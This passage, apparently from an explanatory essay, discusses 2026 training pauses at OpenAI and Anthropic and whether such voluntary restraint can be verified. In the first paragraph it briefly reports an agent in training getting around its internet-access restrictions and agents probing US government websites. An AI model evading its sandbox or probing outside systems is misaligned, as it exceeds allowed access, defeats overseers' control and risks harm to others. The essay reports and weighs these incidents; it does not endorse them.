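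OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the Hugging Face attack had forced the company to pause training, and Brockman said that it had also paused a quarter of its production engineering projects so that engineers could work on security. In September, after its own systems had misbehaved, OpenAI again paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, at what it called a "real competitive cost". Accounts of the cause differ. The Press Trust of India reported that an agent in training had got around restrictions on its internet access, while the Associated Press linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer.

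Anthropic's delay in November was different because no incident prompted it. The company postponed the start of pretraining, the first and longest stage of building a model, from November to January. WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Amodei considers the delay of at least six weeks substantial, since American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He said Anthropic would extend it if safety work had not progressed enough. The company also planned to try a 14-day version of his waiting period. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that more than 100 additional employees were due to move to safety and security work.

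Six weeks is a large part of a lead of a few months, but it is small compared with the acceleration METR found. If Anthropic now develops AI twice as fast as before, stopping all development for six weeks a year would still leave it progressing about 1.8 times as fast (2 × 46/52). Delaying one training run stops much less work than that. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in the same month.

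Nobody outside Anthropic could confirm the delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that the company is the only source for both the original date and the new one, and that it decides when the safety work is good enough. The company had already told investors about a delay of more than a month in October, before its shares went on sale. A false statement to them would have had legal consequences, so the delay is probably real. The shares rose almost 16 percent on the day of the essay, which suggests that investors did not expect to lose much from the delay, although index funds also had to buy that day.

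Anthropic can fairly say that it has given up more than six weeks. It held back its model Mythos from February to June 2026, and Amodei thinks this used up a good part of a several-month lead. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, agrees that several of the company's choices required large sacrifices, but suspects that circumstances forced some of those choices. Holding back a finished model also leaves the company free to use it for research.

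These cases support voluntary restraint more than a cynic would expect. Two companies in a close race stopped valuable work more than once, though no law required it. But each company set its own terms and decided when to resume, and the only pledge that could have bound one of them for long ended before anyone tested it. InfoCom reports Amodei's own warning that one company's retreat from its voluntary commitments is enough to endanger the public. None of the pauses shows what a company would do if its safety work were unfinished and a rival were about to overtake it. Anthropic may face that choice in January, and its embedded evaluators will be able to report what it does.
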